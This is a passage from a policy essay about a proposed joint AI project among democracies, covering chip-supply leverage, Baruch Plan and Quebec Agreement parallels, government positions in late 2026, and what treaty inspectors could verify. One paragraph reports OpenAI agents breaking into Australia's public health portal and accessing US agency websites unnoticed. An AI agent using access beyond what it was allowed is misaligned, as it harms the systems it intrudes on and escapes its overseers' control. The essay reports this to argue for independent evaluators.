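Japan has already tried something similar. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip-making materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, while companies found other suppliers and the government paid to develop local ones. Japan removed the last of these controls in 2023. A country threatened in this way learns not to depend on the one threatening it, and the United States is already trying to depend less on others. TSMC has begun making advanced AI chips in Arizona, though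 it still needs Dutch machines.

The United States can also retaliate. ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for its machines, and Washington has used its control over American technology to influence where ASML sells the machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never allowed an EUV machine to go to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences for advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). So far, Washington has used chips to pressure other countries far more than other countries have used chips to pressure Washington.

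How much an embargo would matter depends on timing. If American computing power were doubling every year and the supply of new chips stopped completely, the United States would have 71% of the computing power it had expected after six months, and half after a year. That would be a serious loss in a race lasting several years, but it might make no difference in an intelligence explosion that ran for six months on chips already installed.

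The three countries therefore have enough leverage to demand a real vote, but only if they act together and early. Washington could pressure each of them separately, which supports Forethought's advice that the allies form a coalition before they negotiate.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to give up a monopoly on a decisive technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the country at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. It would license safer activities and inspect for secret ones. Once these controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile of about nine. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

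Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out the controls. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans would have kept their bombs while inspectors learned where the Soviet mines and factories were. Countries friendly to the United States would also have had a majority on the authority, and the Soviet Union would have lost the veto that protected it in the Security Council. Stalin had already ordered a full-scale effort to build a bomb, so gentler terms might not have persuaded him either.

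The dispute over who should go first could easily recur with AI. Washington would want the allies' money and chips before it gave them real votes, and the allies would want the votes first. American officials in 1946 also overestimated their lead, and a government that expects to stay ahead for decades has little reason to share. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to make one, but it needed only four.

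The comparison with the Baruch Plan is weak in other ways. The plan needed a rival's consent, so it is a better guide to a treaty with China than to a joint project among democracies like "Intelsat for AGI", which needs only allies to begin. The country that was behind refused the offer in 1946, but today the country ahead is more likely to refuse. Inspectors could also look for uranium mines and enormous factories, whereas a thief can copy an AI model onto a few disks.

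### An American promise to an ally

Britain's experience is closer to what the allies would face. In the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In 1944 they secretly agreed to continue their full collaboration after the war.

In August 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with any country. Most of its members had never heard of the secret wartime agreements on atomic cooperation with Britain. Britain had contributed scientists and early research, but it lost access within a year of the war's end. It gave up its right of consent over American use of the bomb in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1952. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

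The promise to Britain failed because it didn't bind the people who came after the two leaders who made it, not because anyone in Congress had set out to cheat. The allies in an AI project should therefore insist that Congress approve the terms publicly. Even then, a president might withdraw without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences and Donald Trump did in 2019 from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

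### Where governments stood in December 2026

President Trump has rejected joint control of AI. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that plans for international control were a "globalist scheme" and that his country wanted no part in them, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that he said the Justice Department would monitor the technology instead. Earlier that month he had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and written that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

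On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed any form of "robust" regulation, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard, or "globalist" regulation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The Bloomberg wording would rule out strong American laws as well as international ones, and neither wording leaves much room for a foreign veto over American AI.

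Congress will be friendlier to regulation from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses after winning them in November. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), said strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Congress can't negotiate a joint project by itself, and a formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, Congress could more realistically fund inspectors, demand evidence from the companies and write down terms that a later president might offer.

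Other governments have moved closer to a common position. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. That last function resembles the trigger in MacAskill's plan for a convention.

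Nine governments and nine companies signed a further declaration in Paris on 9 November. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, though their own government did not. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The criticism seems fair, because the text gives nobody the power to check whether a shutdown mechanism works or to order a company to use it.

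The table shows which of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan appeared on each list when it was published. The September call stayed open for others to join.

| Country | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | No |
| New Zealand | No | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
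| South Korea | No | No |
| Germany | Yes | No |

Six of the eight possible American partners supported at least one of the two texts, so there is some basis for a coalition. But South Korea, which could pressure Washington fastest, supported neither. Signing a declaration is also far less risky for a government than stopping memory chip exports.

Britain has the next chance to bring these efforts together, because it will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Its four guardrails are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check safeguards, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham said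 that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. But he has warned that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow (Reuters, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The compact would not give governments joint control over any AI. The G20 also works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia, so any of them could weaken the compact. It could still be useful if it produced a common way to report incidents and test models, which a later institution could adopt.

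The United Nations has forums for discussing AI but no power over its developers. In 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel to assess AI and a dialogue in which governments discuss rules for it. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. In September the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre (2026) noted in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral system with independent oversight to manage AI's risks. He pointed out that Cold War rivals had accepted the need to manage a shared danger.

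At the same meeting, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed that countries pool money and computers to develop a leading open-source model, arguing that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers. The plan resembles MacAskill's threat of a rival project. In negotiations, the partners could offer to cancel the project before finishing it, but once they published the model's weights they would have nothing left to withhold, and China would have the model too.

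China says it wants international rules, but not the kind of coalition that Amodei or MacAskill describes. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it supported a central role for the UN, equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and respect for national sovereignty. It opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. Neither China nor the United States joined the leaders' call in September 2026.

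China could plausibly accept a UN inspection body that treated all countries alike, but it would see a club of democracies that controlled the chip supply as an attempt to hold it back. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping also meet directly, and an agreement between them could slow the AI race while giving countries such as Canada or Kenya no say.

### What could inspectors check?

If the United States did sign, its partners would need to know whether it was keeping its promises. Large computing sites are the easiest thing to check. MacAskill's draft treaty would require the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. Finishing such a run in a year would take about 79,000 chips:

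10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 79,000

With cooling and other equipment, those chips would use about 110 megawatts, as much as 90,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a building big enough to hold them, along with its power lines, and electricity companies know who is buying the power. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, but a site that could train a leading model would still be hard to hide.

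Inspectors could also count chips as they left the few factories that make them. The United States accepted similar inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket factory in Utah and checked what left it, while Americans did the same at a Soviet factory. Counting chips shows where they went but not who uses them. The United States made its new rule on data centres in five countries partly because Chinese customers can use chips abroad over the internet.

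Someone has to be inside a developer's operations to learn what it is doing with its chips. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He wants governments to require every frontier company to admit evaluators, who would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. In a joint project, each member could choose some of the evaluators, and every evaluator could report to all members at the same time.

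Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that one of OpenAI's agents broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox. An evaluator required to report to Australia could have told it weeks earlier. Görgen also describes how Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of two US government agencies without the company noticing. Evaluators who rely on a company's own records would probably have missed this too, so they need their own tools.

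### What could they miss?

Better training methods weaken every limit on computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the earlier model with an eighth of the computation, or about 10,000 chips and 14 megawatts, which would fit inside an ordinary data centre. The treaty could lower its limit each year, but inspectors would then have to check many more businesses. The members could instead try to stop dangerous methods from spreading, which would mean controlling what researchers publish and where they work.

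Secret use is even harder to detect. Someone who already has a finished model can plan a coup or search for weaknesses in an ally's computers without another giant training run. From outside, chips doing this work look much like chips answering customers' questions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that even the company that made a model can't see what the military asks its copy to do.

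The United States would probably keep foreign inspectors out of classified sites. Its partners could ask it to declare how many chips it had sent there and compare the answer with factory records. That would limit the amount of secret computing without revealing its purpose. The partners would still have to accept some risk, because even a few chips running the right model can do a lot of harm.

If the host instead seized the project's computers, everyone would notice, but they might not be able to do anything about it. MacAskill's switches, split model weights and the threat to stop supplying chips are all meant for this situation. They work best early on, because the temptation to break the agreement grows as the AI becomes more powerful, and the threat of a chip embargo weakens as the host stockpiles chips.

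Members could slow this process by delivering chips in small monthly batches and keeping much of the computing power abroad, so that the United States would always have another delivery to lose. But eventually the AI might be able to run factories and armies with the chips the United States already had, and withholding deliveries would no longer give the members leverage. They would need to settle whom the AI obeys before then.

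### Would more members mean more leaks?

MacAskill accepts that involving more governments could make it harder to keep the AI secure. If each government with full access had a 3% chance of letting the weights leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 24% with nine such governments and about 9% with three.

Critics of a joint AI project could reasonably point to the atomic bomb project as an example of secrets leaking through an ally. Klaus Fuchs came to the American laboratory at Los Alamos with the British mission and gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist in the same laboratory, also passed on information about that bomb, so the Soviet Union would still have had a spy there if the United States had kept the British out.

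Supporters also argue that a member government with a vote and a share of the profits has less reason to spy on the project, or to build a less secure rival whose weights it might publish. This is a good argument for admitting countries that could otherwise build advanced AI themselves. It is a weaker argument for giving them a complete copy of the weights, since they could vote and inspect without one. It also doesn't address the danger of theft by China, which would have at least as much reason to steal from a joint project as from an American one.

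Some supporters think a limited leak might be useful, because if one government took over the project, others with similar AI could resist it. That benefit would matter little if whoever stole the model used it to make a biological weapon. The members could get most of the same protection by giving a few trusted governments secure copies in advance, though this would create more places to steal the model from.
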